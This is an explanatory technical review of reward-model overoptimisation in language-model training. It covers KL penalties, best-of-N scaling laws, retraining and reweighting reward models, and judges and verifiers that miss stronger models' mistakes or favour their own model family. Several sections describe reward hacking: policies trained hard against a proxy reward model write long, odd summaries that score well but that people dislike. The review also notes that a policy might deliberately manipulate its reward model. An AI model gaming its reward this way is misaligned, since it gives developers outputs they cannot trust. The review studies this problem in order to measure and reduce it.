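Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust the scores by training several policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, some lightly and some heavily. Labelers then compared the results with the Reddit users' summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the labelers' preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, until the model was giving high scores to summaries that people disliked. The worst policy wrote long, odd, poor summaries that still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

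The final 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of pairs of summaries by the fine-tuned 6.7B model, but on only 62.3% of pairs by the 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning. The labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from about 71% to about 60%, though the second figure comes from a small sample. Two summaries by the same well-trained policy are probably harder to tell apart, so the drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the reward model's judgment had worsened.

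### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers usually measure the distance between a trained policy π and its starting point π₀ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over outputs y written by π

The ratio measures how much more likely the trained policy is than the original to write the output y. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats. Suppose a model begins 10% of its summaries with "Help!" before training and 50% afterwards, and nothing else changes. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats.

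Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy trained on

r(x, y) − λ ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score for output y to prompt x. The penalty encourages the policy to keep its outputs varied and discourages it from writing text very different from what the reward model saw in training. Its strength λ makes a large difference. Against the same 1.3B reward model, one policy ended 3.8 nats from its starting point with λ = 0.10, and another ended 19.0 nats away with λ = 0.05. The policy that wrote the odd, poor summaries had moved 250 nats.

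Best-of-N sampling also moves the distribution of outputs, although it trains nothing. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be the probability that a random output scores lower than a given one. For a single random output, all values of u between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For the best of n, the density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of this density gives

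KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of 64 candidates, the divergence is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. It grows slowly because each additional nat requires almost three times as many candidates.

### A "gold" reward model in place of people

Tracking quality throughout training takes a very large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold reward model", whose scores they treated as the truth, was a 6B reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

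They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold scores of its answers. They set the average gold score of the initial policy to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

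Best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it fades. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

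The following table shows a best-of-N curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25. These values are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

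The first 16 candidates provide 90% of the possible gain. The curve is so flat around its peak that using 1,000 candidates instead of 64 makes little difference to the gold score, though it takes more compute. If β were half as large, the peak would be at d = 4 instead of 2, and the gold score there would be 2 instead of 1.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The predictions held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the results used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning is known to be wrong for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

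*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N sampling, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact curve.

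### What changes the curve

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, the curves still fit when α was the same for every proxy size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while one pass over four times as many improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out.

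A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6B policy started with better answers than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two policy sizes are weak evidence about much larger models. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

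Reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-N sampling did for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. KL is therefore useful for following one method over time but not for comparing two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

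The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without it, so stopping training earlier would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran their other experiments without the penalty.

These regularities hold for averages over many prompts, but individual prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy given 10 candidates picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

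The gold model is not a person, so the experiment can't measure any difference between the labels it produced and what people want. It measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. Both the gold model and the proxies were also built from GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that neither score reveals. That is why the human judgments collected by Stiennon and colleagues matter. They show the same rise and fall, though with far fewer measurements.

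### Why the quality falls

Gao and colleagues relate their curves to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One cause is random error in the proxy. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, then selecting for a high proxy score also selects partly for high noise. When the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score adds only 0.75 points of gold score on average. The gold score would still keep rising on average, so this kind of error cannot explain why it peaks.

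A second cause is a relationship that held in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose people like summaries of 50 words best and like others less the further they are from that length. A very simple reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each word. If all the comparisons involve summaries of 20 to 40 words, people always prefer the longer one, so the best fit is a bonus per word. The policy then learns to write longer summaries. Once its summaries are 60 to 80 words long, the best fit would be a penalty per word, but the reward model still adds the bonus.

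In this example, the summaries have changed but people's taste has not, which statisticians call covariate shift. A million more comparisons of summaries between 20 and 40 words would not help, because a bonus per word is already the best fit such a simple model can achieve on them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that cannot match human judgment everywhere fits it best where its training data lie. When the policy changes, different parameters become the best fit. Training against the old parameters may therefore not lead to the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons of the original model's outputs.

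The argument depends on the reward model being too simple. A model that could represent human judgment exactly would learn it everywhere from unlimited data, since a language model gives every text at least a tiny probability. Real reward models are much more flexible than a bonus per word, but their data is limited, so they can also fail because no comparison covered the kind of text the policy now writes, as the disagreements among the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues showed. The results of Gao and colleagues fit either explanation, because larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both helped.

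### Reweighting old comparisons

The standard statistical remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. Instead of collecting new data, one gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones. Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair of answers by

w = [π(a) / π₀(a)] × [π(b) / π₀(b)]

where a and b are the two answers, π₀ is the model that wrote them and π is the current policy. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write answer a and half as likely to write answer b, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The probability that a person prefers a to b does not appear in the formula, because it is the same whichever model wrote the answers.

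The weights can become extreme. If the current policy is just 10% more likely to choose each token of a 50-token answer, the ratio for that answer is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A few pairs can then dominate the training, and the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. In their language-model experiments, they therefore flattened the weights, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001, which reduces a weight of one million to about 1.014.

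Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be ideal, but it would take far too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues split training into two or three stages and retrained the reward model between them. They also changed the KL penalty to measure the distance from the previous stage's policy instead of from the original model. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored the policy's answer above a reference answer. The standard method is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model.

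| Model and task | Fine-tuned only | Standard method | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

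The gains are large for summaries and smaller for chat. The first row averages three training runs, and the others come from one run each. The win rate also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, provided both the labels and the final verdicts.

It is less clear that the importance weights caused the improvement. In a separate test with a single run per variant, the standard method scored 59.6% and the full method with two stages scored 68.6%. Keeping the old reward model and changing only the KL penalty gave 67.5%, most of the improvement. A third stage raised the full method to 71.7%, so retraining the reward model may add something. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method did. Because the flattened weights are nearly equal, the experiments support training in stages more strongly than they support importance weighting.

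The method needs no new labels, but each stage requires retraining the reward model and calculating the probability of every old answer under both the original and the current policy. Developers who bought or downloaded their comparisons often can't calculate the probabilities under the original policy. More frequent retraining made the results worse, perhaps because Ackermann and colleagues also reset the value function, a network that predicts rewards and steadies the training, and it was inaccurate for a while after each reset. If the policy has discovered a new trick and no old pair contains anything like it, weighting can't make up for the missing examples.

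### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

New human comparisons of the current policy's outputs can cover such tricks. Stiennon and colleagues collected such comparisons over four rounds. They trained a reward model, used it to produce better policies, had labelers compare those policies' summaries, and trained the next reward model on all the comparisons so far. Adding up the sources they list for each round shows how the data changed.

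| Round | Comparisons | Share with a summary from a reinforcement-learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 42,000 | 0% |
| 3 | 47,000 | 6% |
| 4 | 65,000 | 23% |

About half of the comparisons added in the fourth round were between two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning policy. These comparisons teach the reward model to make the distinctions it will need during further training. Because the same model wrote both summaries, the reward model can't use authorship to tell which is better.

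The policies that supplied the fourth round had moved between 3.8 and 19.0 nats from their starting point. The two final policies, which trained against the fourth-round reward models, ended 14 and 18 nats away. Those distances are within the range the labelers had covered, although two policies can move equally far in different directions. Fresh data always lag behind the policy, which starts to change again as soon as training resumes.

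The project does not show how much the fresh summaries contributed. The later reward models also had more and cleaner data and better training settings, and Stiennon and colleagues chose which policies to sample as they went along. They included the same kind of comparison in most batches to check whether the labelers' standards were shifting, and found little change.

Gao and colleagues calculated what repeated retraining should achieve. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

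R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining over k rounds adds βd ln k compared with a single round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and so does going from two to four, so each further round adds less. The peak also moves k times further out. The initial slope α does not improve, because a new reward model with the same amount of random error wastes the same share of the optimisation on noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

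The main obstacle is cost. The comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and every new round needs more.

### Feeding the policy's internal states to the reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method intended to keep a reward model up to date without new labels. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as lists of numbers called hidden states. Huang and colleagues found that pairs of answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. R2M passes the policy's last-layer hidden states to the reward model along with the answer.

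R2M adds a small module that extracts relevant information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the answer. At first, the reward model uses only its own representation, but the hidden states gain influence as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this module and the output layer, which takes much less compute than retraining the whole reward model. R2M returns only a score, whereas some methods update a critic that writes out its verdicts.

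R2M builds each training pair from several answers to the same prompt, treating the answer the reward model scored highest as better than the one it scored lowest. The reward model therefore produces its own training labels, which carry any bias it has towards long answers. R2M also adds a loss term that widens the differences between scores, because answers to the same prompt grow more alike during training.

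On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses a language model as the judge and corrects for length, a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters won 28.4% of comparisons with a fixed reward model and 34.5% with R2M. R2M also raised a 3B Qwen2.5 policy's result on that benchmark from 21.9% to 24.8%, and a 2.8B Pythia policy's result on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. The hidden states seem to matter, since the Llama policy reached only 25.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise. Retraining the output layer on the reward model's own rankings, without hidden states, gave 31.0% on the chat benchmark but lowered the result on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%.

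Huang and colleagues also report that the reward model became more accurate on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. Its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% in the Qwen experiment and to 78.6% in the Llama experiment. This is encouraging for a method that trains on its own labels, but the test set is fixed, so it does not measure accuracy on what the policy writes at the end of training or whether the scores remain calibrated as the policy changes. Rewards were also higher during training with R2M, but this is weaker evidence because R2M's loss is designed to spread the scores apart. The higher win rates are better evidence that the policy improved, at least as measured by the benchmark's judge. Testing for overoptimisation would require training well past the usual stopping point and comparing the scores with fresh human judgments, as Stiennon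 and colleagues did with their summaries.

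## Judges trained on older models and tested on newer ones

A generator's outputs can also change without any training against the evaluator. When a developer replaces a language model with a newer one, the existing judge has to grade answers unlike those it trained on. Detectors of machine-written text have the same problem. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a judge loses this way and how much retraining restores.

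The experiments used two sets of questions with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 competition math problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology. Nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four weak solvers got 17% to 26% of their answers right and five strong ones got 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the same weak solvers got 35% to 43% right and the strong ones got 56% to 69%. The weak solvers date from June to October 2024 and the strong ones from September 2024 to March 2025.

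Singh and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B as judges. Each judge reads a question with one right and one wrong answer and has to pick the right one. For each training pair, GPT-4o wrote several judgments with reasoning, and the answer key showed which were correct. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate the correct judgments. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make a correct judgment more likely relative to a wrong judgment of the same pair. A third method adds the two losses together.

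Singh and colleagues used each recipe to train an "old" judge on answers from three weak solvers and a "new" judge on answers from three strong solvers. Both datasets cover the same questions and the same model families, for example Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 on the weak side and Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 on the strong side. Harder questions or an unfamiliar family therefore cannot explain a difference between the two judges. No judge trained on answers by its own base model, which keeps self-preference out of the training data.

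### Why both answers come from the same solver

Suppose each pair had contained one answer from Gemma-3-12B, which is right 49% of the time on DeepScaleR, and one from Gemma-2-9B, which is right 17% of the time. If the two models succeed independently, Gemma-3-12B gives the right answer in about 82% of the pairs with exactly one right answer. A judge could therefore score about 82% on those pairs by recognising Gemma-3-12B's style and always picking its answer, without evaluating the mathematics.

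Singh and colleagues therefore took both answers in every pair from the same solver, so a judge can't choose between them by recognising which solver wrote them. The pairing doesn't remove every shortcut. If a solver's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, length still predicts the label. A judge can learn a cue like this from one group of solvers that doesn't help it judge another group.

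The results are also limited to questions near the limit of what each solver can do, because a solver contributes a pair only if its 20 attempts at a question include at least one right and one wrong answer. Between 36% and 65% of the DeepScaleR questions met this condition, depending on the solver.

### What old judges lose and retraining restores

All scores are consistent accuracy, on which random guessing scores 25%. The table gives differences in percentage points on questions not in the training data, with the average over judges and recipes in brackets. Singh and colleagues tested all three judges on DeepScaleR but only the two Mistral models on MMLU-Pro.

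| Comparison | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge: strong solvers' answers minus weak solvers' ("future-proofing") | −6.2 to −0.9 (−3.6) | −1.8 to −0.1 (−0.9) |
| Strong solvers' answers: new judge minus old ("refresh advantage") | +0.3 to +7.6 (+4.1) | +1.3 to +4.4 (+2.7) |
| Weak solvers' answers: new judge minus old ("backward compatibility") | −3.3 to +2.1 (−1.1) | −0.2 to +1.4 (+0.7) |
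| New judge: weak solvers' answers minus strong solvers' ("compatibility shift") | −3.4 to +1.9 (−1.6) | −2.0 to −0.4 (−1.0) |
| Untrained judge: strong solvers' answers minus weak solvers' | −4.7 to −2.7 (−3.5) | −1.4 to −1.3 (−1.4) |

Every old judge did worse on the strong solvers' answers. The 24B judge trained with SFT and DPO together dropped the most, from 71.4% to 65.2%. Its new counterpart scored 71.1% on the same answers. Each test used 2,500 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

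Singh and colleagues conclude from the first row that judges trained on older models generalise poorly to newer ones. But the last row, which comes from their raw scores, shows that the same models lose about as much before any training as judges. On DeepScaleR they lose 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 after training on weak answers, and on MMLU-Pro the untrained judges lose slightly more than the trained ones. The drop therefore mostly shows that strong solvers' answers are harder to judge, whatever the age of the judge's training data.

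The other rows give better evidence that the training data matter. On identical DeepScaleR test pairs, new judges beat old ones by 4.1 points on strong solvers' answers but trail them by 1.1 points on weak solvers' answers. If strong solvers' answers were simply better training data, the new judges should have gained on both. Untrained judges do better on the weak solvers' answers, but after training, eight of the nine new DeepScaleR judges do better on the strong solvers' answers.

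Even so, most of what a judge learns from older models' answers carries over to newer models' answers. With both losses, Ministral-8B's score on strong solvers' answers rose from 29.1% to 53.3% when its training data came from weak solvers, and to 60.9% when the data came from strong solvers. In eight of the nine DeepScaleR comparisons, data from weak solvers gave at least three quarters of the improvement that data from strong solvers gave. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO alone, where it gave slightly less than half.

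The main effects on MMLU-Pro go in the same direction but are smaller. There, a new judge could replace an old one with almost no loss, even on old answers. On DeepScaleR, the replacement lowered the score by up to 3.3 points, and the 24B judge lost accuracy on weak answers under every recipe. Singh and colleagues suggest that the shift matters less for knowledge questions than for long chains of reasoning. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in format and amount of training data (10,000 pairs compared with 70,000).

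They also write that larger judges benefit more from retraining. That holds on MMLU-Pro, but on DeepScaleR an 8B judge gained the most, 7.6 points. With DPO alone, the 24B judge gained 4.4 points there, while the two 8B judges gained 4.3 and 7.0.

### Updating an old judge

Training a new judge from scratch for every generation of solvers is expensive, so a developer could instead continue training the old judge on the new solvers' answers. Singh and colleagues tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO, giving each old judge one further pass through the strong solvers' data. The table compares these judges with judges trained on only one kind of answer.

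| Judge | Answers tested | Old judge | Old judge after the update | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak solvers' | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| | Strong solvers' | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak solvers' | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| | Strong solvers' | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Weak solvers' | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| | Strong solvers' | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

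On strong answers, the update raised the Llama judge's score by 3.3 points and the other two judges' scores by 0.0 and 0.7 points. Judges trained from scratch still lead the updated ones by 3.7 to 4.3 points on these answers. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' claim that the advantage of training from scratch "largely disappears" after the update. The values they plot as the remaining advantage are the updated judges' gains over the old ones.

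They also report that the update made the judges more balanced, because the gap in accuracy between weak and strong answers shrank for all three. For Ministral-8B, the gap shrank only because accuracy on weak answers fell. Since the gap can shrink without the judge getting better at either kind of answer, the two accuracy scores are a safer guide.

The updated judges did improve on new answers to questions from the training set, by 2.5 to 3.3 points on strong solvers' answers. The update reused the questions from the first round of training, so the two Mistral judges may have learned more about those questions than about the new solvers' mistakes. Training them on new questions might have worked better.

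The comparison doesn't show that updating is a bad method in general, because the new judges made three passes through the strong answers and the updated judges made only one. The result also depends on β, a DPO setting that controls how closely the judge must stay to its starting point. The table shows results for the stricter setting. With the looser one, the Llama judge reached 38.4% on strong answers, but the 24B judge fell to 62.4%, below the old judge it started from.

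### New questions cost more than new solvers

In use, a judge also has to grade answers to questions that were not in its training set. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new answers to its training questions and on answers to questions it had never seen, all written by the same solvers. On DeepScaleR, 17 of 18 judges did worse on the unseen questions. The average drop was 4.9 points, and the largest was 10.2, for the 24B judge trained on strong answers with both losses. On MMLU-Pro, all 12 judges did worse, by 1.1 to 4.5 points. The untrained models' scores on seen and unseen DeepScaleR questions differed by at most 1.7 points, so the unseen questions were not inherently much harder.

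The answers were new in both tests, so a judge couldn't have memorised them, but it could have learned the solutions to the questions, because the training pairs show which final answer is right. This is likely to have helped, because Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its result with the answer it is judging. When GPT-4o rejected correct answers to hard mathematics problems, its reasoning included a flawed solution of its own in 39.1% of cases. A judge that has learned the solution avoids such mistakes, but only on questions from its training set.

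A judge's accuracy can therefore depend more on whether the questions are familiar than on the age of the solvers. The 24B judge just mentioned scored 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on new ones, a drop of 10.2 points that a test on familiar questions alone would miss. Switching its training data from weak to strong solvers raised its accuracy by 5.9 points.

### Why strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch

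Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation for the drop in the untrained judges that doesn't involve training data. Their verifiers were general models that received only a prompt, so they hadn't been adapted to any particular group of solvers. The tests covered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems.

Strong and weak solvers fail on different problems, which could distort such a comparison. To measure how often verifiers catch mistakes, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer from each solver per problem. They did the same with correct answers. The true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, was above 70% for most pairings and approached 100% for the strongest solvers. The true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier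 rejects, fell steeply as solvers improved, as in the drop from 68% to 17% for Qwen2.5-72B described earlier. Nearly all verifiers showed this pattern in all three domains.

Two solvers can make different mistakes and reach the same wrong answer. Suppose a fence is 30 metres long and has a post every 3 metres, including one at each end. It needs 11 posts, but both solvers answer 10.

- The weak solver writes that there are 10 gaps and that a fence always has one more post than it has gaps, "so we need 10 posts".
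- The strong solver writes that 30 divided by 3 is 10, that each 3-metre section needs one post, and that the fence therefore needs 10 posts, and it confirms that 10 times 3 is 30.

A verifier can reject the weak solver's answer just by reading it, because its last sentence contradicts the one before. The strong solver's answer follows logically from the wrong assumption that there is one post per section, and even its final check comes out right. To find the mistake, the verifier has to question that assumption, for instance by drawing a shorter fence.

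In an example from Zhou and colleagues, models had to find the probability that two people who each choose one of the first six primes get an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then contradicted itself and answered 1. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the verifier, rejected this solution and worked out the correct answer, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both people choose 2, reasoned consistently from there and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer and repeated the faulty assumption in its explanation. It was evidently able to solve the problem, but didn't do so when the solution looked sound.

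To test the explanation on a larger scale, GPT-4.1-mini was used to search about 99,000 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. Such errors became rarer as solvers improved. This supports the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model and may also overlook contradictions in polished text. If it does, part of the trend would come from the same effect that the trend is supposed to explain.

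The same mechanism could explain why new judges do better. When wrong answers often contradict themselves, a judge can effectively lower its training loss by looking for contradictions. A judge trained on strong solvers' answers gains less from this and more from checking assumptions. It should still notice most blatant contradictions, which would explain why new judges do only slightly worse on old answers. Neither study tested this directly, for example by counting how often old and new judges miss each kind of mistake.

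Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters for mathematics answers. Both verifiers accepted more wrong answers as the solver got stronger, which reduced GPT-4o's lead. Using the more capable verifier did not solve this problem in their experiments.

### Strength, age and style

In the study by Singh and colleagues, the newer solvers are also stronger and write differently. The weak and strong groups overlap slightly in release date, since Ministral-8B, a weak solver, came out a month after two of the strong Qwen2.5 models. But the scores pool all the solvers in each group, so we can't use this overlap to separate the effect of age from that of strength.

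Zhou and colleagues tested a July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, which is newer than the solvers it judged, in addition to their 15 original verifiers. Like the others, it caught fewer mistakes as the solvers grew stronger, so the decline can occur even when the judge is newer than the solver. Two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering showed a similar decline, and the decline persisted when the researchers changed the verification prompt.

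Zhou and colleagues also include solvers of the same generation in several sizes. When GPT-4o filtered the answers to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the accuracy gap between Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 points. They attribute this to the smaller model's mistakes being easier to spot. However, a filter that treats both models alike would also narrow the gap. For example, if it accepted 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, it would raise accuracies of 70% and 80% to 91% and 95%. The rejection rates on shared problems are therefore better evidence for an effect of solver strength than the shrinking gap is.

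It is uncertain how far the results extend to current models. Most of the solvers are open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the strongest in the DeepScaleR experiment solved only half of the problems. The Hard2Verify results for leading 2025 models are consistent with these findings, but its problems were also harder.

Both studies also use questions with a definite answer and label each response by its final result, a method that often misses faulty reasoning on Olympiad problems. Essays and advice have no answer key, so a developer would have trouble noticing that a judge had become less accurate on newer models' responses, and the size of that loss is unknown.

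Neither study separates a solver's style from its strength. Strong solvers may write more orderly and confident answers, and verifiers may respond to that style as well as to the logic. One could test this by having a strong model rewrite weak solvers' wrong answers in its own style while keeping the mistakes and contradictions. If verifiers then accepted many more of them, style would be part of the cause.

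## Reward models that favour the model family they come from

Singh and colleagues never trained a judge on answers by its own base model, but most reward models are not kept separate in this way. They usually start as copies of a language model, as in the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, so they begin with everything that model learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. A reward model may therefore tend to give high scores to the kind of answer its base model would write.

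While building RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues looked for signs that reward models favour the model family they come from. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real chats. The prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on topic) and ties (questions with many right answers). In every domain except ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones.

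Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models to see what a reward model keeps from its base model. Several started from Tulu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. The table shows the best reward model from each starting point, all trained on the same preference data.

| Starting model | Average score | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
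| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT and DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and so are the reward models built on them. The one built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct beat a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 69.9, by 1.7 points. That lead may be due to chance, because there are only 183 mathematics prompts and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Both Qwen reward models lead the Tulu and Llama reward models in the table by at least 5.5 points. The reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has the lowest safety score in the table.

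### A lean towards the base model's own answers

In a separate test, Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 chat prompts from eight models and had each reward model rank the eight answers to every prompt. They used ranks because different reward models score on different scales. Then they averaged the ranks and compared reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen.

Each group of reward models ranked the answers of its own base model, or of close relatives, higher than the other groups did. The eight models that wrote the answers are not equally good, but every reward model ranked the same answers. If Qwen's answers were better and all reward models judged equally well, all three groups would rank them equally high. Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight but statistically significant, and show it in a bar chart without giving its size as a number.

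The preference data also affected the rankings. Some of the reward models were trained on the Tulu preference mix, 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and others on the Skywork mix, about 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets. Those trained on the Tulu mix ranked Tulu's answers higher. This is unsurprising, because the mix includes answers from the Tulu SFT model and was also used to train the Tulu DPO model. When Malik and colleagues compared only reward models trained on the same preference data, the reward models still favoured their base models.

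Shared style is one possible explanation, but real quality could produce the same pattern. Suppose Qwen gets a hard calculation right and the other models get it wrong. A reward model built on Qwen is more likely to recognise the correct answer, so it rightly ranks Qwen's answer higher than other reward models do. But if a base model has learned something false, its answers will repeat the error, and a reward model built on it may fail to penalise the mistake. Separating these explanations would require knowing which answers are right and testing whether a reward model still favours its own family among the wrong ones. The 977 prompts came from an unfiltered pool of chat questions, with no labels showing which answers are right.

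### Values carried over from pretraining

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of quality by asking questions without a right answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work by some of the same researchers had scored every token in the vocabulary as a reply. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

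The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 variants of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. It used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, friends, family). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have contributed to the differences.

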